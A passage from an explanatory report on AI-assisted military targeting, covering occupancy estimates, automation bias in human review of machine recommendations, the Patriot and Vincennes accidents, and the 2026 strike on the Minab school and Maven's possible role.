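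All these figures are shares of the incidents in which civilians were harmed. The *p* in the formula is the share of all strikes that hit a wrong target. It is usually much smaller, and calculating it also requires knowing how many strikes harmed no one.

### Counting people by their phones

In Gaza, Israeli forces used software to estimate how many people were in a building. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the software relied mainly on phone use across the neighbourhood, and that officers did less surveillance of the individual building than in earlier campaigns. The +972 article on Lavender described a similar calculation, in which a house that normally had ten residents was counted as having five if the army believed that half the neighbourhood had left. One of the article's sources said the model was "not connected to reality" and recalled the bombing of a house in which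 several families were hiding. Israel says its strikes comply with the law of war.

Phone data covers a whole city and updates within hours, while a population table may describe a neighbourhood that has since emptied. Phone data could be quite good at showing whether a district is nearly deserted. But young children don't carry phones, and a power cut can make a crowded street look abandoned in the data.

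Averaging causes a more serious problem. Suppose 1,000 people live in 100 houses and half the people leave. The model assigns five people to each house, but the 500 who stayed have gathered in 25 houses, 20 to a house. Five would be the right average if the force picked houses at random. But when it waits for a listed man to come home, as the "Where's Daddy?" program reportedly let operators do, he usually comes to one of the occupied houses, so the strike endangers about 20 people rather than five.

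The difference can determine whether a strike goes ahead. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that she was worried by reports that Israel had raised its limit from one civilian to 15 for each high-level Hamas operative. Under a limit of 15, a strike on a house would be allowed if the estimate were five civilians but not if it were 20.

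No published test compares the phone-based counts with the number of people actually in the buildings. The reported errors come from officers' accounts, which show that the model sometimes failed badly but not how often. A fair test would need to compare predicted and actual occupancy house by house, since an accurate total for the district could hide the kind of error in the example.

### Alerts and fresh images

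Lewis and Ilachinski propose software to watch for civilians who enter the target area after the estimate is made. They found that people or vehicles entering unnoticed were among the leading causes of civilian harm in recent U.S. operations. Drone operators often zoom in on the target just before firing, and by the time they notice a passer-by, it may be too late to abort the attack or steer the weapon away. Some units in Afghanistan learned to zoom out again before deciding to fire. Software could monitor the wider view while the operator concentrates on the target.

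Suppose that civilians enter the area late in 40 of 1,000 strikes. The software detects 32 of these cases and gives a false alert in 5 percent of the other 960, or 48. Of the 80 alerts, 32 are correct, or 40 percent. That is a good enough reason to wait and look again, though it would be a poor reason to attack someone. The main drawback of a false alert is the delay, which could let the target escape or leave troops under fire. If half of the correct alerts arrive in time to act on, the software prevents harm in up to 16 cases.

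Their second proposal is to compare the images behind the original estimate with new ones taken shortly before the strike. Staff may have made the estimate days or weeks earlier, and when Lewis and Ilachinski wrote, there was no standard tool for checking whether anything had changed since. Extra vehicles beside a building, for example, might mean that visitors had arrived. Similar change detection could reveal that a barracks had become a school, but here the signs are smaller and the changes happen faster. Differences in shadow or viewing angle could trigger false alerts, and people who arrived on foot and went indoors would be hard for the software to detect.

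Neither tool would help if the target was wrong, unless the new information made someone question the identification. Lewis and Ilachinski therefore also suggest software that warns operators when the vehicle they are tracking may no longer be the one they started with. Judging by the misidentification figures, this could be more useful than a better count of bystanders, at least in campaigns against people who travel by car.

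There is little test evidence for any of these tools. Lewis and Ilachinski cite no trials of the civilian alerts, the image comparison or the vehicle warning. The Australian field experiments they mention tested a different function, the recognition of protective symbols such as the red cross. They say the experiments showed it was useful but give no figures. They also reviewed the 2021 Kabul strike and found that several of their proposals could have addressed its causes, but choosing the right alert is much easier when the outcome is known.

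Palantir has demonstrated software that detects civilians moving near a target and prompts the user to confirm or reject each detection, but no error rates have been published. In June 2025 a U.S. Air Force squadron tested an AI tool that made recommendations to dynamic targeting teams. The stated aims were to reduce mental effort and speed up the work, so even a successful test would provide little evidence about civilian harm.

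### Checking estimates against results

Lewis and Ilachinski say that armed forces do not refine their damage estimates against actual results. A weather forecaster can do this by counting how often it rained after forecasts of a 30 percent chance. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it routinely updates its method with analysis of weapons and strikes. Both statements could be true, because engineers can use strike data to correct the radius of a blast without anyone comparing the predicted casualties with the number of people killed or wounded.

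The result of a single strike is almost no evidence of whether an estimate of 0.5 deaths was right, so estimates have to be checked over many strikes. If the estimates for a thousand strikes added up to 500 deaths and investigators found about 975, the force would know that something was missing and could then look at how many of the deaths came from misidentified targets. The comparison depends on an honest count, because the estimates will look accurate if investigators record the Tokhar villagers as fighters.

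It also depends on keeping records, and the Pentagon's capacity for this has shrunk. The Pentagon's watchdog, the Department of War (DoW) Inspector General (2026), found that by February 2025 the department's data platform for civilian harm was on track for first use that October. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, cites an unreleased Pentagon report showing that the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and went from 40 staff to nine during 2025. The center is also developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant may help the remaining staff assess more cases, but they would still need the old records to check whether the estimates had been right.

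## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

U.S. officials answer many worries about Maven by saying that a commander makes the final decision. This safeguard protects civilians only if the people who review a target nomination notice when it is wrong. In the accidents and experiments described here, people did best when they had time and separate evidence to check the machine against, and much worse when they had neither.

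### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of looking for evidence oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong direction from the machine. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

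An analyst who approves a strike on a crane truck because the software labelled it a launcher commits an error of commission. It is an error of omission if an officer doesn't look for a clinic next door because the no-strike search returned nothing. Errors of omission are harder to notice afterwards because nothing on the screen shows when someone should have looked.

Psychologists studied both errors in flight simulators in the 1990s. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) compared people who flew with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events that it failed to flag, and they monitored the systems less well than people who had no computer. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and their other instruments. In 2004 Missy Cummings,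 a former Navy aviator, examined the same problem in decision aids for urgent tasks, including displays for planning missile strikes. This early work showed that people make these errors, but its error rates would be a poor guide to how often someone using Maven makes them today.

### Why reviewers stop looking

One cause of these errors is the machine's good past performance. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more of them with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. It is sensible to check a reliable tool less often, but the harm from missed mistakes can outweigh the benefit of the tool's reliability.

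Suppose software makes 100 wrong nominations and a careful reviewer catches 90 of them, so 10 reach the commander. Engineers then halve the number of wrong nominations to 50, but the reviewer comes to trust the software and catches only half of them. Now 25 mistakes reach the commander, more than twice as many as before the software improved.

Workload matters too, and too little can be as harmful as too much. John Hawley, a U.S. Army psychologist who worked with the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automation often leaves operators with less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's air defence chief, asked Hawley how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

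Busy operators can also lose attention through repetition. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that often halted with an unclear error message and resumed when the operator pressed a key. Some operators did this dozens or hundreds of times a day, and one repeatedly restarted the machine without realising that it was overdosing the patient. A reviewer who has to confirm hundreds of targets in a shift could easily form the same habit.

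Sharing responsibility can weaken a review further, because each person may assume that someone else has looked carefully. Three careful reviewers who each independently catch 90 percent of errors would let through one in a thousand. If each relies on the others and catches only half, they let through one in eight, which is worse than one careful reviewer working alone. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) warn in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that people could also rely too much on the machine and passively approve its recommendations. People can disregard each other's warnings as well as the machine's, as reportedly happened before the strike on the school in Minab.

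### How long a reviewer has

Suppose that ten reviewers are on duty at all hours and that 1,000 targets arrive in a day. The time available for each target is:

10 × 24 × 60 / 1,000 = 14.4 minutes

Keeping ten people at their desks around the clock takes at least 30 people on eight-hour shifts, and the calculation leaves no time for breaks or handovers. If two people must review each target separately, each reviewer has 7.2 minutes per target. At 5,000 targets a day, the number Maven can reportedly process, a single reviewer has less than three minutes per target. Targets also tend to arrive in bursts. If 500 of the day's 1,000 targets arrive within four hours, a single reviewer has 4.8 minutes for each of them.

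Fourteen minutes is plenty of time to see that an image shows a tank, but probably too little to find out whether a former barracks is now a school, if that means requesting a new image or calling another agency. If the same ten people spent 20 seconds on each target, as Lavender's reviewers reportedly did, they could approve 43,200 targets a day.

As Wolf points out, the same number of operators can process fewer targets if they spend more time on each. Spending an hour on each of the 1,000 targets would require 42 reviewers on duty at all times. A commander could instead divide the time unevenly. If 800 of the targets are tanks and launchers far from civilians, and each takes five minutes, the other 200 can have 52 minutes each. The weakness of this plan is that targets can be sorted into the wrong group, so a school that the records still describe as an isolated barracks will get only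 five minutes.

### Patriot, 2003

Patriot's radar detects aircraft and missiles, its software classifies them, and its launchers fire interceptors. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, U.S. Patriot units engaged 11 targets. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18. Three airmen died. This is another example of the base-rate problem, because friendly aircraft in the sky far outnumbered Iraqi missiles.

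The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew therefore had reason to think they were under attack, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. A fault in the Tornado's IFF, the device that identifies an aircraft as friendly, may have contributed. According to The National Interest's *Fact*, the British ultimately blamed this fault. The crew contributed to the mistake by accepting the classification. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the Patriot incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved firing on a misidentified track.

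After losing the Tornado, commanders put the launchers on standby so that someone would double-check before firing. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only for crews to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found the F-18 instead.

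After the machine produced a false track, the director mistakenly gave the order because he either did not know or did not remember what "ready" would do in automatic mode. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, and he has a good case. Commanders had added a human check without making sure that its operators understood how it worked.

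The Army had also taught its crews to rely on the system. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged the Army to trust automatic mode, and the Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. According to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and a later review criticised training that consisted of "rote drills". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Vane worried about "unwarranted trust in automation" among the crews. Hawley had warned of such accidents in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some stake in this explanation, but the official reviews broadly agree with him.

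### USS Vincennes, 1988

Aegis is the U.S. Navy's ship-based counterpart to Patriot. In July 1988, the crew of USS Vincennes, one of the first ships to use it, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed nearly 300 people. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian fighter.

According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another U.S. warship, USS Stark, the year before.

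The misidentification was therefore human, but the reason for it is less clear. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, while Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the crew rejected it. Sailors who see a correct reading but distrust it need better reasons to trust the system, whereas sailors who never take it in need a clearer display or fewer distractions. The 2024 wording seems safer, since neither account shows that the crew considered the correct reading and dismissed it.

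The Navy trained its crews to question Aegis more than the Army's crews questioned Patriot, but crews who doubted the machine could still fire on the aircraft. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to send aircraft to look at the contact. If time was short and no correct reply came, the manual said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A friendly aircraft with a faulty device could therefore be treated as hostile.

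### How often people follow wrong advice

Accidents show what can go wrong but not how often, since investigators rarely study the cases where an operator corrected the machine. In experiments, researchers can count both the mistakes people catch and the ones they miss. The largest experiment with a military task is reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and decided whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its tail. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in testing, and whether it was right.

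People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after getting its advice. The rate was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little. But a changed answer can be a correction, and the average participant got only 53 percent of the practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, so following the advice was not obviously a bias.

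In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They also separated good changes of answer from bad ones, using only the easier pictures, which participants could check against a guide. They estimated from a statistical model that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for civilians.

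These rates probably understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because they seem to include people who had already chosen the wrong answer and had no reason to change it. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the civilians 52 percent. If their first answers in the real rounds were as accurate as in practice, then when the advice was wrong, the cadets abandoned about 11 percent of their correct answers and the civilians about 35 percent.

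People deferred to the machine much more in a harder test. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

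When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67 percent online. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online. The robot's agreement made people about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although it was no evidence that they were right.

Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not model real military procedure. Participants did not know that the advice was random, and those online rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so it was understandable that they changed answers they were unsure of. But real reviewers may face a similar situation when they judge a few seconds of poor video and never learn whether earlier nominations were right.

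The timing of the advice may matter as well. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, funded by the British defence ministry's laboratory, in which 17 people in virtual-reality headsets identified objects from a drone at dusk. A marker on each object turned red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if it did not. When the marker was wrong, people answered correctly 50 percent of the time if it took its colour instantly, and 61 percent if it did so about a second or more after the object was highlighted.

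The difference suggests that people do better when they look before seeing the machine's answer. But the slow AI was also more reliable, at 90 percent against 78 percent, and some people may have answered before its colour appeared. Baker and colleagues also combined the individual answers into simulated teams of eight. When all eight members saw the same wrong marker instantly, the teams reached only 74 percent accuracy, compared with 100 percent when the wrong marker was delayed. Real teams, unlike these simulated ones, would also talk to each other.

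None of these recent experiments tested errors of omission in targeting. In the aircraft studies, people who received no advice could not revise their answers, so the researchers could not observe what they would have missed. This is a large gap because no-strike searches and civilian-detection alerts can both lead a reviewer to take the lack of a warning as evidence that no protected sites or civilians are present. The wider research is also limited. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on reliance, found that many used members of the public or paid online workers and that about a third used simulated AI.

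### When people reject good advice

People also reject correct advice from machines. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) tested whether people would use AI advice less if they were concerned about how they looked to others. Those with this concern followed the advice 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. They knew the AI was right 85 percent of the time, but the answers they substituted were right only about 25 percent of the time. An officer might similarly overrule good advice to avoid looking dependent on a computer, or accept bad advice because overruling it would look reckless.

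Soldiers can be quite sceptical of a machine's advice, at least on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decision-making, people who received ethical advice from a robot often doubted that a program could understand morality, and none described following the advice blindly. This is weak evidence about targeting, because people may defer without noticing or admitting it, and they may trust a computer to recognise a tank but not to resolve a moral dilemma.

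Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion" in 44 percent of the cadets' trials and 45 percent of the civilians', much higher rates than they found for automation bias. These figures appear to count every trial in which the AI was right and the person did not switch answers, presumably including many in which the person was already right. They therefore do not show that people rejected good advice nearly half the time, or that cadets and civilians were equally likely to reject it.

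Too little trust can be dangerous in war. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This greatly reduced the risk to friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask. Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky no more missiles came. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects every nomination will catch all the wrong ones, but will also block valid targets.

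### Do training, explanations or a first judgement help?

The West Point result suggests that training may help. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the civilians, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they took the test three years after the civilians and received a small course credit for taking part. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

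After 2003, the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications and had them practise cases like the ones that had gone wrong. But Hawley reported in 2017 that courses had not become much longer, that operators still changed jobs before they became expert, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He recommends training on difficult and unfamiliar cases rather than drills, because a crew that has only practised routine procedures will handle unexpected situations as poorly as the software does.

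Explanations may not help much. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Telling users how well a system has been tested does influence them. In the experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, although the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

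The evidence is somewhat better for designs that make people think for themselves. The same 2025 review found that the most effective designs encourage users to verify the machine's output independently. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making users deliberate for a while before the AI gives its advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals.

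Holbrook's participants all gave a first judgement, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed, so asking for one is not enough. They had seen the image only briefly and had to judge from memory. The cadets in the easier rounds could compare the aircraft with a guide, and they reversed their judgements much less often. The tasks and the people also differed, but a first judgement probably holds up better if the reviewer can return to the evidence when the machine disagrees. For a suspected barracks, that evidence might be a recent image or a local map that the software did not use. Finding and reading it could easily take the whole 14.4 minutes.

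## What went wrong in the strike on the Minab school?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the U.S. and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The evidence strongly suggests that they were U.S. Tomahawk cruise missiles, aimed at the school because U.S. records still listed the building as a military site.

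Satellite images, videos and witnesses provide good evidence about the building and the attack. The evidence about the decision to strike is weaker. It comes mostly from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon had not published its investigation by early November.

### From naval compound to school

The school building was once inside a compound of the naval branch of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Reuters found that a wall separated the building from the base by mid-2015, while NPR dated the separation to between 2013 and 2016. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) compares satellite images from 2013, 2016 and December 2025. By 2016 the building had its own walls and gates, and the compound's guard posts were gone. The December 2025 image shows people outside the school.

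Satellite images show a football pitch at the school by August 2017 and murals on the outer walls by 2018. A Reuters investigation, published in the Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found dozens of photos of the pupils online. Reuters also found the school in a local business listing and saw playground markings in satellite images from the months before the strike. Anyone who looked the site up or checked a recent image had a good chance of discovering the school.

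The school belonged to a network of 59 schools affiliated with the IRGC. The Associated Press (2026) reports that some pupils were children of officers at the base, while others came from local families. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), referred to the site in May as "an active IRGC base", but Minab's mayor said the military had moved out about 15 years earlier. Whether the base was active matters for the other buildings that the missiles hit, but it gives no reason to attack the school, because its pupils and teachers were civilians regardless of who ran it.

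### The target record and the approval

According to a New York Times report quoted by Airwars (2026), CENTCOM officers created the target coordinates using outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post's sources said the building was labeled in intelligence as a factory or an arms depot. Either label would have made it look like a military objective.

A U.S. official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that this finding did not spread far enough between agencies and staffs. The people who developed the target did not know about it. Similarly, before the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a few U.S. officials knew where the embassy was, but nobody asked them.

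In July 2026 CNN reported that military intelligence systems had displayed warnings that the information about the target was out of date, and that users ignored them. If this is right, the users had a specific reason to check the record. Ignoring the warnings is hard to excuse if only a few targets carried them, but if most did, users may have learned to click past them.

Even then, checking would have been feasible. If 600 of the first day's 1,000 targets carried a warning, and an analyst needed ten minutes to compare each one with a recent image, checking them all would take 100 hours of work. Ten analysts could finish in ten hours if they already had the images.

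Officials told Bloomberg in September that staff had less time to compile targets because President Trump had asked for an overwhelming aerial assault in the last days of February. The officials described the strike as a "cascade of preventable failures". It is not publicly known who validated the target, what evidence they looked at or how long they had.

Representative Thomas Massie, who cited the strike in an article of impeachment against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in November, said that "there's no fog of war on the first day". His argument has some merit, because the school was at a fixed location and U.S. forces had been gathering in the region for weeks. Doctrine allows shorter checks for dynamic strikes, but this strike had little in common with those.

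### The missiles and the hours that followed

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and at 10:15 Iranian state media announced that schools would close. Teachers in Minab phoned parents to collect their children. One mother told an Iranian news outlet that the school called her at 11:08. Her husband arrived at 11:20, just as the missile struck, and it killed him and their daughter.

Other accounts put the first hit on the school between 11:16 and 11:22. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, and the broadcaster Sky News reconstructed the attack and found that nine strikes hit the area in about a minute and a half, and that the school was the fourth building hit. The Reuters investigation found signs of at least seven explosions along a line about 325 metres long.

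By most accounts, two missiles hit the school, though Iran's education ministry said three and the Associated Press could not verify the number. A teacher who survived said the second came less than a minute after the first, but a Red Crescent doctor described a longer gap, during which the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and phoned their parents. If the teacher is right, nobody could have learned of the mistake in time to stop the second missile.

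TIME (2026) reports that experts consulted by the New York Times and CNN matched fragments shown on Iranian state television to a Tomahawk, although TIME could not verify where the fragments came from. The investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the IRGC compound while smoke was already rising from around the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have these missiles. Trump suggested that Iran might have some too, but offered no evidence. In late June he was still saying, "I don't think it was us."

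Forensic Architecture argues that U.S. forces had a chance to reconsider before they attacked the area again. Iranian outlets began reporting at 1:47 p.m. that a girls' school had been hit, and further strikes reportedly came at about 2:30. By then, rescuers and parents had been searching the rubble for well over an hour.

A U.S. official told the Associated Press that the military knew it had struck nearby but needed time to verify the Iranian reports. Forty-three minutes is probably too short for a proper investigation, but it is long enough to compare a reported school's location with the morning's aimpoints and hold fire on one compound. A pause would have come too late for the children killed in the morning, but it could have protected the people who came to look for them.

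### How many people died

| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, March 2026 | 168 | All 168, according to officials in Geneva |
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156, including a foetus | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, updated October 2026 | 157 to 168 | 123 to 125 |
| U.S. military | No deaths acknowledged | No deaths acknowledged |

Airwars' minimum of 157 deaths is the best-documented figure, because it counts only people whose names Airwars found. Airwars also recorded between 95 and 111 injured. Iranian authorities gave inconsistent numbers at first. On 3 March the judiciary's news agency said at least 110 schoolchildren had died, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. Some U.S. writers still use a toll of at least 175, higher than any figure in the table.

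Boys and girls studied on separate floors of the school, and the prosecutor's list of pupils has 73 boys and 47 girls. Many reports, however, call it a girls' school and say most of the victims were girls.

### What the inquiries found

By 11 March, according to officials who spoke to Reuters, CBS News and the New York Times, a preliminary U.S. inquiry had found that U.S. forces were probably responsible, had not meant to hit a school and may have relied on old data. But Cooper later told Congress that the inquiry's only outcome was that someone had brought the strike to his attention. He also said that the Minab strike was the only one of 39 reported incidents that "correlated with a US strike", which comes close to admitting U.S. responsibility.

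Human Rights Watch (2026) called the attack unlawful on 7 March, before anyone had firmly established who fired the missiles. It found no sign that the school had a military use, and small round holes in nearby roofs suggested precision weapons. It also said that if the IRGC was using the rest of the compound for military purposes, Iran had put the school at unnecessary risk.

Amnesty International analysed more than 30 satellite images, 28 videos and 30 photographs, and interviewed three people outside Iran who knew the town or the school. It concluded that the United States could and should have known the building was a school. Its evidence supports this well because the images show what an analyst would have seen, although they can't show whether any analyst looked.

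In September, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack that amounted to a war crime. It said that the school was "the intended point of impact" and that U.S. forces had acted recklessly, despite knowing of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

The mission and the preliminary U.S. inquiry agree more than this suggests, because a force can hit the building it aims at and still be mistaken about what it is. They differ over how culpable the mistake was. Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, said that an honest mistake would not necessarily be a war crime, but that relying on old data might be one if it reflected "a reckless lack of care".

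CNN's report about the warnings is important for judging the officer who approved the strike. An officer who saw a warning about this particular record and approved the strike anyway took a known risk. If a database user received the warning and never passed it on, that weakens the case against the officer but not the case against the system.

### Which safeguards failed

Positive identification failed when staff treated a school as a lawful military target. The missiles apparently hit the intended building, so the mistake was about the building's status. U.S. doctrine also calls for a second identification just before an attack. It is unclear whether staff skipped this step or carried it out using the same old record.

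Recent images of the school existed. Amnesty's picture of people outside it was from December 2025, so it was at most 89 days old on the day of the strike. That is within the 90-day limit that the Joint Chiefs of Staff normally set for images used in damage estimates. U.S. forces have their own satellites and did not need to rely on commercial ones.

The no-strike list did not stop the attack, possibly because the school was missing from it or because staff failed to search it. The first explanation seems more likely, because the official who spoke to the Associated Press said that target developers did not know the building was a school. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, said it was well known there that the list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped when Hegseth cut the office. If the same outdated record made the school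 a target and kept it off the list, this was a common-cause failure.

The compound also contained a clinic, another protected site, which had opened in January 2025. The attack damaged the clinic and killed a pharmacy technician who worked there. If the no-strike list was at fault, it may have missed the clinic too.

Much less is known about the estimate of civilian harm. An estimator who accepted that the building was an arms depot would have had no reason to count pupils. If the records had shown a school there, the estimate would have depended heavily on the time of the strike. The education ministry said the school had 264 pupils, and Saturday is a working day in Iran, so the estimate could have run into the hundreds for a daytime strike but might have been close to zero for one at night.

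Allowing for a small chance of misidentification would also have changed the estimate of expected deaths. A 1 percent chance that the building was a full school adds about 1.6 expected deaths, using Airwars' minimum of 157 deaths. Planners could not have known the toll in advance, but they could have asked what else might occupy a building whose target record was about ten years out of date.

### What part Maven played

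U.S. forces used the Maven Smart System in the campaign and struck more than 1,000 targets on the day they hit the school. Cooper said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike, according to *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News. None of this shows that Maven selected the school.

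Accounts of AI's role in the strike differ. Officials cited by Bloomberg listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with gaps in the information about the site and cuts to civilian-protection staff. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign said people were at fault. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a similar view from former officials, who said that the AI systems largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may be unable to keep up.

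These accounts are compatible, because software can work as programmed by correctly retrieving an old record, and staff can still rely on it too much by assuming that someone has checked the record. None of the officials' accounts suggests that an image-recognition model mistook the school for a depot. Change detection might even have helped by flagging the football pitch.

Several important details are still unknown. Maven may have proposed the building, ranked it above other targets, or only displayed it after officers had chosen it. The warning about the record's age may have appeared on Maven's screen, or only in the underlying database. A language model may also have summarised the file and left out the warning. Each possibility would require a different fix.

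The Pentagon has said little about what went wrong. Hegseth declined to comment on the preliminary findings. Representative Sara Jacobs said that she and more than half of the House Democrats wrote to ask about the strike and were told only that an investigation was under way. When Bloomberg asked the Defense Intelligence Agency about the flaws in its databases, the agency did not address them directly and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts, according to The Decoder.

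Outside critics disagree about how much to blame the technology. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab to the U.S. strikes on the Kunduz hospital in 2015 and on a family in Kabul in 2021. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that the mistake required AI. The record had been wrong for about a decade, and planners without Maven could have made the same error.

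Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence. It argues that asking whether a program misidentified the school is too narrow, because AI can make existing failures worse by changing the conditions in which people make judgements. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible.

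The argument about amplification is plausible, because a faster campaign leaves less time to examine old records, but the Minab strike alone cannot prove it. To show that speed mattered at Minab, investigators would need to know when the building entered the target list and how long reviewers spent on it. Maven's speed would explain little if officers had added the building years earlier and reviewed it without hurry, but the case against the faster process would be much stronger if it went from database to approved target in the last days of February.

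*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. His view is less convincing if he means weapons that choose their own targets, because a Tomahawk flies to coordinates that people have loaded. At Minab, those coordinates appear to have been the problem.

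### The unpublished report and the changes since

In March Cooper ordered a fuller inquiry, led by a general from outside CENTCOM. It can include sworn statements and lead to disciplinary action. In May Cooper told Congress the inquiry was nearly finished, and by July CENTCOM was reviewing the findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike and that the military had delayed a related intelligence review.

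Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that 25 senators pressed Hegseth and Cooper in a letter on 13 July. The senators also asked CENTCOM for measures to prevent another such strike. Hegseth has said that the report will come out "when the appropriate time is right". In early November, more than eight months after the strike, the Pentagon still said its investigation was ongoing, whereas it had accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike in less than a month.

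The delay makes it hard to tell what the military has changed. When CENTCOM released its Kunduz investigation, it also listed its corrections, such as loading the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off. The best-documented change to Maven since Minab is its expansion. Nine days after the strike, the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a permanent budget programme, which did not in itself correct old records.

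The Decoder reports that the agency is behind schedule in replacing the old target database with a new one, known as MARS. Some targeting experts hope that software will compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The Pentagon has since announced an initiative on agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, which The Decoder describes as a move in the same direction.

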